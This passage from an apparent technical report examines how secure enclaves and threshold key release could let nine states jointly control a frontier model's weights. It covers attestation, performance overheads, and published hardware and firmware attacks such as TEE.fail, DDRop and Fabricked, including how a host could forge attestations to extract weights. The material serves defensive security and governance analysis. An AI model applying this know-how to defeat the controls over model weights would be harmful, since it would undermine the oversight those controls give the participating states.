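Code can enforce limits on volume and access fairly easily, but a ban on military use is harder to enforce because the program would have to judge the purpose of a question and can't control an answer after sending it.

Each state must also know that the program it reviewed is the one in the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every step must be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave image. Otherwise, whoever controls an unreproducible step could add something. If full reproducibility isn't achievable, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or relying on a build that an independent party has already examined.

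Members could divide the work, as in QuorumOS, where one group approves the manifest and another holds the key shares. The share holders can rely on signatures from a threshold of the approvers. In the nine-state project, technical agencies could examine the code and governments could hold the shares. Each share holder also signs the manifest when it contributes its share, which leaves a record of who consented to which manifest.

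The parties may take longer to agree than the computation takes to run. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and other staff of the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, reports a pilot that was meant to let the Institute test a model without seeing it and without showing Anthropic the test. The pilot used an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the confidential test.

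A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of both assets. Each organization then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave received the real assets, ran the test, returned the result and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Nearly 27 minutes of that went to preparing and agreeing on a very small job, while transferring the assets, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Nine governments reviewing the software for a frontier model would need far longer, but they would have to repeat the review only when the software changed.

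### How the checks can fail

A genuine attestation can be out of date. Suppose the host extracts an enclave's private key through a flaw that the manufacturer later fixes. If custodians accept old attestations, the host can present that enclave's attestation a year later, receive six contributions and decrypt them on an ordinary computer. The random number in step 4 prevents this, because an old attestation can't contain a number that the custodian has just chosen.

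Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta initially missed this check in a system built to run AI on private messages using AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The auditors found 28 issues before launch, eight of high severity. One was that the attestation contained no timestamp or random value from the user's device, so an attacker who had compromised an enclave once could have impersonated it indefinitely. Meta fixed this by tying each attestation to a specific connection.

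An attestation that covers only a random number doesn't stop an attacker from relaying messages between a custodian and a real enclave. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) observes that a valid identity and a valid attestation prove little if they belong to different machines. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), connections are vulnerable if the attestation covers only a random number, but if it also covers a server certificate, the attack requires a leaked private key. The nine-state protocol encrypts each contribution directly to the attested public key, so an attacker in the middle would likewise need the enclave's private key.

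Neither measure shows where the machine is, so the host could redirect the custodians to a genuine chip in a laboratory equipped for physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization vouch for the machines it owns. Similarly, the custodians could use the manifest to list the identity of every chip they had inspected.

An older version of the program may pass all these checks and still have a known vulnerability. An attacker could start a retired version that the key service still accepts, exploit it and obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. To prevent it, the custodians have to remove retired versions from their lists promptly. A threshold reduces the risk because the host would need six custodians with outdated lists, and four with updated lists could block the attack.

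Firmware versions also need checking. WhatsApp's software used to accept the patch level that AMD's firmware reported about itself, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer one. The software now takes the patch level from a certificate that AMD signs.

Attackers can also exploit whatever the measurement leaves out. WhatsApp's enclave read a configuration file after the enclave had been measured, so a malicious insider could have used a setting in that file to load extra code while the attestation still looked correct. Zeke Mostov, in *Trusted Execution Environments are secure*, cites an audit of Venice's encrypted AI inference, which found that administrators could gain access without any trace in the attestation. The software on the GPU server also went unverified, and requests could continue even if the next server failed its checks. Mostov builds a competing product at Turnkey,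 but the findings suggest custodians should check that the manifest covers settings as well as code, and that the program refuses to send weights to any machine that fails attestation.

The custodians might also approve a program that permits export. It need not contain an obvious "copy weights" command. A backup function, a crash report that includes memory, or an update mechanism that loads unapproved code would do. The host would be using the program exactly as six states had allowed. Only a careful review of the code beforehand can prevent this. (Forged attestations, which would defeat even a careful review, are a problem of the hardware.)

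Finally, a custodian may lose control of its own share. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, edits the key service's access policy and decrypts the weights. If several custodians kept their shares with one cloud company under the host's jurisdiction, the threshold would provide little protection. Custodians would do better to keep their shares on separate systems in their own countries. For especially risky models, the two companies also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs it.

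### Withdrawing consent

Once the enclave has the weights, a custodian can't withdraw consent by withholding its key share. The model keeps running until the host stops it, unless the program requires regular permission to continue.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a demonstration of such a program. A model's owner, called the custodian, leases the model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The enclave starts empty. It attests to the custodian's server over an encrypted connection, and the server then sends the model. Before every inference, the enclave checks with the server that the user still has queries left. If the custodian shuts the server down, the enclave refuses all further requests.

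The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical model, on an Intel processor with SGX, an older enclave technology that protects a single program. Both the query limit and the off-switch worked. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the system was not necessarily ready for deployment, because it ran without GPUs and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The paper suggests that the United States could one day lease advanced models to allies this way. The allies in the nine-state project would also want this kind of control over the host.

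The nine states could adapt the idea by requiring six signatures on each renewal. A permit might cover one day or one million queries, and if it wasn't renewed, the program would stop and erase the weights. If four states changed their minds during a six-month trial, the host would lose the model when the current permit ran out. Erasure would not affect a copy the host had already extracted by breaking into the enclave.

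The system has to treat a state's silence as refusal. If the model kept running until six states objected, the host could block their objections by cutting the network connection. But treating silence as refusal also lets a network failure or four uncooperative states stop a service the others depend on. Shorter permits make withdrawal faster but accidental stoppages more likely.

A daily permit, unlike a limit on the number of queries, also requires a clock that the host can't slow down. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says its Nitro enclaves get the time from a security module independent of the host.

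### Who holds the keys in existing systems

Most published systems for protecting models have one key holder. A joint paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic offers design principles but no test or performance figures. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference. The paper covers running the key service at the cloud company that runs the model, on a machine belonging to the model's owner, or inside the enclave itself. None of these options divides the key among several parties. The paper leaves confidential training out of scope, so it offers no detailed design for sealing checkpoints.

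It interprets RAND's guidance as requiring that, at the two highest security levels, the key to the weights stay inside an enclave. Threshold release meets this requirement only loosely, because six custodians can pool their shares and recover the key outside the enclave. Each custodian could keep its share in its own enclave, as *Dstack* describes for its key service's servers.

OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, a submission to a US government agency, proposed that a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee share control, with any two able to approve a use. OpenMined acknowledged that the complete system did not yet exist and estimated that, with investment, it could be ready in two to three years. In the pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute, both organizations had to approve the code, but they did not share a key, and each released its own asset.

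*System and method for privately hosting machine learning models and collaborative computations* (Rademacher, Gharibi and colleagues, 2026), a US patent, comes closer. It describes an enclave that hosts a model on an encrypted file system. A service provider and a customer each hold part of the master key, and after attestation they use multiparty computation to unlock the file system together. The inventors argue that an enclave protects a virtual machine from the owner of the hardware but can't protect the virtual machine's co-owners from each other. A patent doesn't show that anyone has built the system, and requiring two parties to both agree is simpler than requiring 6 of 9 to agree.

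Threshold release to enclaves is already used commercially for cryptocurrency. AWS reported in June 2026, in an article written with Turnkey's technology chief, that Turnkey had operated for almost four years and secured millions of wallets and private keys. When Turnkey deploys new software, each operator builds it independently, checks that the measurements match the attestation, and only then submits a key share. This is good evidence that the procedure can work routinely, though Turnkey's enclaves have no GPUs. The operators also all belong to one company, so the threshold protects against a dishonest employee but not against the company or a government that can give it orders.

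*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses threshold release to settle disputes about AI outputs. An operator runs a model and publishes the encrypted request and answer. If somebody challenges the answer, key holders release their shares of a private key only to enclaves that pass attestation. Several enclaves then rebuild the key, decrypt the record and run the model again. The scheme protects users' requests and the model's answers, but not the model's weights. Rebuilding the key is a weakness, because every enclave that checks an answer holds a private key that could decrypt other records.

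Two blockchain projects offer related services. *PASS* describes dstack's key service as a network of enclaves that compute application keys by multiparty computation, release them after checking an attestation, and require a threshold vote to replace them. *Dstack* says only that its simple design makes threshold key generation possible. Mysten Labs' *Seal White Paper* describes key servers that jointly control decryption under rules written into a blockchain program, such as one that lets a user decrypt after a certain date. Those rules control who may decrypt, but the nine states also need to control which program does the decrypting.

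None of the systems in the table below combines a threshold of independent organizations, GPU enclaves and the weights of a large model.

| System | What the key holders release | Who must agree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute | A small medical model | One custodian | Demonstration on an Intel processor |
| Trask and colleagues | GPT-2 and a five-row test set | Two organizations, each for its own asset | One pilot on an H100 |
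| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The data key for a model's weights | One key service | Design paper |
| Rademacher and colleagues | The master key to a model host's file system | Two parties, both required | Patent |
| Alves and colleagues | A private key to requests and answers | A threshold of key holders | System paper |
| Turnkey | A master key that protects wallet keys | A threshold of one company's operators | Almost four years in production |

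## What enclaves cost in inference and training

The custodians release their key once, but the enclave then runs for weeks or months, and any slowdown affects the members the whole time. On a single well-configured server, the enclave slows inference by about 1 to 3% and training by roughly 10 to 27%. Frontier training uses thousands of servers, so single-server figures are a poor guide to its slowdown.

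### A charge per command and a charge per byte

Enclaves add almost no time to the arithmetic. The weights are readable once they are in the GPU's memory, so the GPU multiplies them as it would without protection. The delays arise when commands or data move from one chip package to another.

Asad and Grunseid measured these delays on a server with eight B200s. They ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, changing only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and whether TDX protected the virtual machine. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting short delays. But the paired design is sound, and they published bad results as well as good ones.

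A GPU runs many small programs called kernels, and the CPU sends a command to start each one. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds (µs) without protection and 15.7 µs in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid then wrote a test program that imitates one step of a language model, in which the model produces the next token (a word or part of a word) for each of eight users. A step, which requires 181 commands, took 2.64 milliseconds (ms) without protection and 6.36 ms in confidential mode, 2.41 times as long. With CUDA graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of commands and replays it in response to a single command, a step took 2.50 ms without protection and 2.59 ms in confidential mode, a difference of 4%.

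They derive a simple rule from this:

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs.

vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, sends about 185 commands per step even with graphs. The rule predicts 2.2 ms of extra time, and they measured 2.28 ms, which lengthened a 4.51 ms step by half. The rule is only approximate, though. It also predicts 2.2 ms for the test program without graphs, where the real difference was 3.7 ms. And when all eight GPUs belonged to one enclave, each command cost about 31 µs.

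GPUs that share a model also exchange partial results over NVLink, and Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Confidential mode lowered the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18%. Serving more users at once does not reduce this overhead per user, because it grows with the number of bytes transferred, but it does reduce each user's share of the overhead per command, because one command can start work for many users.

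Traffic between GPUs carries a fixed charge as well. A very short message took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar toll of 10 to 15 µs per exchange on eight B300s, a later Blackwell chip. They found almost the same toll on eight H200s, which are Hopper chips with unencrypted NVLink, so encrypting the link can't be the main cause. They suspect setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. (Verma and Drean also have something to sell: their company, Tinfoil, runs models in enclaves for customers.)

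Blackwell's confidential mode also turns off multicast, the feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their partial results. The switch is outside the protected boundary and can't read the encrypted numbers, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves and send more data to one another.

### Inference

The best multi-GPU results in Asad and Grunseid's paper are for MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights. It served 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced 1.5% fewer tokens per second. Eight GPUs produced 2.8% fewer in one session and 3.6% fewer in another, each with five runs per mode. These figures are consistent with NVIDIA's claim that confidential mode delivers 98% of unprotected performance.

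The loss depends heavily on the length of the answer. With 256-token answers, it was 14.4% on eight GPUs. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, and the GPUs have to wait while they exchange large amounts of data. When the model generates the answer, the exchanges are much smaller and mostly overlap with other work. A longer answer therefore spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens.

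The loss also depends on how engineers divide the model among GPUs. If they split every layer, the GPUs must combine their results after each one, and longer prompts mean more encrypted traffic. In a test with short answers, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. Qwen3.5-397B is also a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. Asad and Grunseid placed whole experts on different GPUs and did not split the attention layers, and the model's loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

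Unpatched software loses far more throughput: SGLang, another serving program, lost 34 to 39% on a single B200 running the small model Qwen3-8B. After each step, the CPU has to copy back the new tokens, and it normally prepares the next step while the copy finishes. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle between steps. A patch moves the waiting to a separate thread. With the patch and full graphs, the loss on one GPU was mostly around 1% or less, though a few long requests lost up to 6.5%. That test used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it isn't an exact before-and-after comparison. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which matched an unprotected run.

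The nine states' 1 TB model would need all eight GPUs of a B200 server, so 3% is a better estimate than 1.5%. Even 3% is a little optimistic, because their model is more than four times the size of MiniMax-M2.7. Verma and Drean ran another large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s with unpatched vLLM. The time between tokens rose by 118% for a single request and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. With serving software that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode, they report increases as low as about 1%.

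Speculative decoding, a popular way of speeding up inference, can also increase the overhead of using an enclave. The system predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more communication between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

So most of the inference overhead depends on software, and six states would have to approve each performance patch. Tuning is also harder, because NVIDIA's tools for timing individual kernels could leak protected data and confidential mode disables them.

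### Loading the weights

The weights cross from the processor to the GPUs only when the model starts. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s per GPU in large transfers, limited mainly by the single processor core that handles each GPU's encryption. Eight GPUs can load in parallel, and each receives an eighth of the 1 TB model:

125 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 12.5 seconds.

Elsewhere the same paper gives rates of 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode and 51.6 GB/s without it. At those rates, loading would take 36 and 2.4 seconds respectively. Reading the file from disk, decrypting it with the released key and checking the attestations would add to any of these times. These delays don't matter for a model that stays in service for months.

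Loading slows the system much only if the operator keeps swapping models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, swapped models repeatedly on one H100 and found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection. They attribute the difference mainly to encryption during loading. The nine states could avoid the repeated loading by giving each model its own servers.

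### Training on one server

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s. A model with 41 billion parameters took 13.95 seconds per step unprotected and 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer in confidential mode. They put the overhead at 10 to 13% for training in bf16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.

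FP8, an eight-bit format, did worse. The 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer in confidential mode, 18.0 seconds compared with 14.5 without it. FP8 is meant to make training faster, but here it was slower than bf16 even without protection, so the run may not have been well tuned. Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs.

They attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but lost bandwidth can't explain all of it. The largest bandwidth loss they measured, 18%, would lengthen a step by at most 22%, even if the GPUs did nothing but exchange data, yet the FP8 step became 24% longer. The fixed overhead per exchange and the loss of multicast probably contribute.

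If the 10 to 13% applied to a whole frontier training run, 90 days would become 99 to 102 days. Verma and Drean's results suggest a larger slowdown. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, throughput fell by 21%, which would turn 90 days into 114. It fell by 30% when they trained only a small add-on to the model, because the fixed overheads were spread over less arithmetic. They did only one run in each mode, and fine-tuning an existing model is not the same as training one from scratch. Still, the difference between the two companies' figures is a good reason to treat 13% as optimistic.

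### Why the published figures differ

Academic and industry teams have also measured enclaves on the older H100, and their results look inconsistent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that throughput on a machine with one H100 was 11.5 to 20.2% lower with the enclave, depending on the number of simultaneous requests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, found losses of 4 to 8%, also on one H100.

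The Zurich team ran Llama 2 7B on a machine with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, while Wang and colleagues ran Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on an Intel machine in Google's cloud. In the Zurich tests, overhead fell with larger batches and longer prompts. Wang and colleagues did not profile their runs, so their data can't show what caused the larger gap. In their tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. An operator who tested only under light load could therefore buy too few machines.

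The studies also calculate their percentages differently. Wang and colleagues divide the gap between unprotected and confidential throughput by the confidential throughput, which gives the extra time needed. For inference, Asad and Grunseid divide the gap by the unprotected throughput, which gives the share of throughput lost. A server that loses 20% of its throughput needs 25% more time for the same work, so the table below converts all the figures to extra time.

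One study reports a far larger slowdown than the others. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for its own multi-GPU protection, so they wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. They checked these programs against a real H100 enclave, but only with one GPU, so the check did not cover the traffic between GPUs that caused most of the slowdown. Blackwell encrypts NVLink in dedicated hardware, so these multiples are a poor estimate for current chips.

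Their explanation of how the cost grows is still useful. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The GPUs then average their corrections to the weights by passing pieces of them around a ring. With *n* GPUs and *k* rounds of averaging per training step, each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt a message

4*k*(*n* − 1)

times. GPT-2-XL needs 142 rounds, so with four GPUs the number is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. When Lee and colleagues averaged the corrections in larger batches, which takes fewer rounds, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

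| Study | Workload | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, four or eight B200s, patched software | 1.5 to 3.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, Qwen3-8B, one B200, unpatched software | 52 to 64% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Inference, Llama 2 7B, one H100 | 5 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference, two models, one H100 | 11.5 to 20.2% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Inference with constant model swapping, one H100 | 45 to 70% |
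| Asad and Grunseid | Training in bf16, eight B200s | 11 to 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training in FP8, eight B200s | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning all weights of Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | 27% |
| Lee and colleagues | Training GPT-2-XL, four GPUs, emulated encryption, after tuning | 203% |

### Beyond one server

The 90-day estimates probably understate the overhead, because they assume that it is proportionally the same for a run on many thousands of servers as for one server. Confidential mode reduces performance most in the network between servers.

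In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA). Confidential mode blocks this on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested. Data has to take a detour through both processors:

GPU → processor → network → processor → GPU.

Data sent between servers also passes through the encrypted bounce buffers between processor and GPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid describe this route but did not measure traffic between servers, and none of the other results in the table includes any. Lee and colleagues expect the processor's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond eight GPUs.

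Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of about 3 GB/s between confidential machines with one GPU each, against 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. In a hypothetical run, each machine exchanges 60 GB in every training step, and the arithmetic takes 10 seconds. At 40 GB/s the exchange takes 1.5 seconds and can run in the background. At 3 GB/s it takes 20 seconds, so even with perfect overlap the step takes twice as long, and a 90-day run becomes a 180-day run. An eight-GPU server might manage more than 3 GB/s because each GPU has its own encrypted channel to the processor. But the data also needs encryption on the network itself, for which Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90%. The network could easily add more overhead than everything that happens inside the servers.

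The weights also need protection during training, so the members would have to accept a slower run, find ways to exchange less data, or wait for better hardware.

Inference is much less exposed than training because the nine states' model fits in one eight-GPU server, so the project can serve more users by adding servers that work independently. Some large services process prompts on one set of servers and generate answers on another, which requires fast transfers of intermediate data between them. A confidential service could do both on the same server, probably with some loss of efficiency.

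### Removing the detour

The detour exists because a confidential virtual machine normally blocks devices from accessing its private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard from the industry group PCI-SIG, specifies how the virtual machine can give a device access. The virtual machine first authenticates the device and checks its configuration. Once accepted, the device can read and write private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe connection. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, the card could again transfer data directly to and from GPU memory, but the custodians would then have to trust the card and its firmware as well.

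The standard helps only once the processor, GPU, network card and operating system all support it. Intel has published a specification for the processor's part, called TDX Connect, and reports that NVIDIA plans to support this approach. Microsoft has promised TDX Connect in future confidential machines on its cloud, but SecurityWeek reports that it gave no timeline. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the hardware and driver support for their system was not yet shipping. That month, Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in software such as the Linux kernel, whose developers had begun adding PCIe encryption in February.

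Rubin's rack-sized enclave should also help. It combines 72 GPUs, and according to VentureBeat each has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as in the equivalent Blackwell rack. More of a training run's exchanges could then stay on NVLink, but a run that fills hundreds of racks would still depend on the network between them.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers frontier model developers Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant to protect models across data centers that other companies run. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, dates the announcement for existing Grace Blackwell racks to 21 October 2026 and lists support for them as expected. The customer must build and harden the host operating system and everything that runs on it. In a joint project, the custodians would have to review all of that software, which is much more than a virtual machine image.

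## How enclaves have been broken, and whose hardware must be trusted

Chip makers designed commercial enclaves to protect a cloud customer against the cloud company's software and administrators. They protect much less well against someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it, as the host state can. An ordinary customer can assume that a large cloud company guards its data centers and would lose business if caught tampering, but the other eight members can't rely on similar assumptions about a host state that has decided to break the treaty.

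*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in systems already in use. Chip makers rely on the data center's operator for physical security, but many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator.

### Reading secrets through encrypted memory

Researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets an observer record the traffic. Their equipment used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. It worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

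The traffic is encrypted, but deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted data. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", the observer sees two patterns there and, after learning what one stands for, can read every later value without the encryption key.

Signing an attestation produces this kind of repetition. The processor computes with a secret number. To save time, it first writes a table of intermediate results to memory, then fetches entries from it according to successive pieces of the number. An observer can record the encrypted table and match each fetch to an entry. With a table of 16 entries, each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number. That number and the finished signature are enough to calculate the signing key.

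Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key in this way from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date. The key certifies other attestation keys, so they could use any computer to sign any report they liked.

Intel's older enclaves for personal computers used non-deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version protects up to 1 TB, and Chuang and colleagues attribute its weaker, deterministic encryption to this increase in size.

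On AMD's newest processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads the memory traffic directly. The keys belonged to an application, not to AMD's attestation system, so the forged reports in the study came only from Intel machines.

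The forged Intel reports also defeated NVIDIA's attestation. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not which computer contains it. Normally the software in the virtual machine authenticates the GPU, and the processor's report attests to that software. When the processor's report is false, nothing connects the GPU to the machine that presents the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's checks with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workloads, including the front end of a language model, ran without protection.

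Two attacks from earlier in 2025 worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, by much of the same team, recorded memory traffic with equipment that cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with the traffic using equipment that cost under $50. It made two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so an attacker could substitute old encrypted data, read an Intel enclave and falsify AMD's attestation.

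### What a forged attestation would do to the nine states

Suppose six states, including the host, vote in good faith to deploy the model, and the host runs the key exchange on an ordinary server with no enclave. The host uses a stolen attestation key to sign a false processor report containing the approved measurements, the custodians' random numbers and its own public key, and attaches reports from genuine GPUs elsewhere in the building. Every signature is valid, so the five other custodians send their contributions, encrypted with the host's public key. The host adds its own contribution, recovers the data key and writes 1 TB of readable weights to an ordinary disk.

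The threshold doesn't prevent this, because six states did consent, but to a program that wasn't running. The custodians' random numbers stop the host from reusing an old report but not from signing a new one. The host has to succeed only once. It could then run the real enclave as agreed, and the other members would have no reason to suspect anything.

A host could also attack the enclave's contents instead of its attestation. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in Intel enclaves. They extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. In the nine-state protocol, the equivalent target is the temporary private key that protects the custodians' contributions. Whether an interposer could recover that key depends on how the enclave's software computes with it.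 Careful programming might help, but the custodians would then be relying on that programming.

Chuang and colleagues suggest two defenses that don't require new chips. Users can check that a machine is in a known data center, which is also the aim of *Proof of Cloud* (2025), or they can accept only specific processors they know are in a secure place. Several blockchain projects are adopting these checks, which should work well against an anonymous operator with a server at home. In the nine-state project, however, the approved location is the host's own data center, where the host could attach an interposer to an approved processor. A list of approved chips protects the weights only if guards or enclosures prevent the host from having unsupervised access to those chips.

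Checking the connection instead of the location has also proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection and found that none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. The nine-state protocol avoids this problem only while the enclave's private key stays secret.

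### Changing what the processor remembers

In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. It uses an interposer with $159 of parts, which an attacker can install in minutes and then operate entirely through software (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The interposer makes the memory module silently discard selected writes, so the processor later reads the old data, decrypts it correctly and continues running.

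The attack works because server enclaves don't guarantee freshness. The memory is encrypted, but the processor can't check whether its contents are the latest ones. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, in which nobody notices a missing entry.

On Intel machines, the researchers discarded the writes that should clear a new page table, which tells a virtual machine which physical memory it may use. Data they had prepared in advance stayed in place, so their own virtual machine could reach any address in memory. They showed two consequences that matter for joint control.

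The first attack also forges an attestation. Researchers started a virtual machine with software of their choice, overwrote the record of what it had started with, and obtained a valid report that listed a trusted program instead. A host could do this with a genuine processor from the approved list and genuine GPUs attached to it, and the custodians would then release the key to a program that exports the weights. NVIDIA could close the gap that TEE.fail exploited by tying each GPU's report to its computer, but that would not stop this attack, because the GPUs really are in the machine.

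The second consequence affects an enclave that already has the key. The researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data, leaving its attestation unchanged. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The memory could contain weights on their way to the GPUs. It could probably also contain the session keys for the link between the virtual machine and the GPUs, because the driver holds those keys inside the virtual machine.

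The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail only read data from one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings, but they consider the attacks outside the protection they promised. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against physical attackers. It declined to list the flaws in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the DDR5 attack. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory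 Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. Both companies gave a similar answer to DDRop. Their documentation had excluded such attacks before anyone demonstrated them.

Intel recommended a stronger setting, called cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it prevents the debug-mode attack but doesn't stop an attacker from forging their own attestation, which is the more serious problem for threshold key release. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. A real fix would therefore need new processors.

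AMD sometimes fixes vulnerabilities that it considers outside its threat model. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it provides firmware updates for one such vulnerability, a physical attack on its security processor. AMD has also announced chips with a sensor layer bonded to the back of the silicon, which detects physical attacks and can stop the chip from starting. However, TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that these belong to the Versal line of adaptive chips, not to the server processors that run confidential virtual machines. AMD cautions that the tamper-resistant chips are not tamper-proof, and samples are due in the second half of 2027.

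### Attacks through software alone

A malicious host may not need to open the server. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gives the operator full access to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. It starts in the motherboard firmware, which AMD's threat model already treats as untrusted. This firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route data inside the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A malicious version leaves them unlocked and diverts the security processor's writes, so the table of memory permissions is never set up correctly. The security processor still reports success. The researchers enabled debug mode after attestation and forged attestation reports, and the attack worked every time.

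The custodians can defend against Fabricked more easily than against an interposer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, for four series of server processors. The attestation shows whether a machine has the required version, so custodians can refuse to release the key to an unpatched one.

But the researchers had reported the flaw in August 2025, so for at least three months, custodians who checked everything correctly could have released a key to a machine whose operator knew how to break it. Unlike university researchers, who tell the manufacturer what they find, a host state's intelligence service would have a strong reason to keep such a flaw secret.

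A patch also can't undo the theft of a permanent secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, derives its attestation keys. If a host had copied this secret before the fix, the custodians would probably have to reject that chip permanently. They would also need a way to find out about the theft.

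### Rowhammer on GPUs

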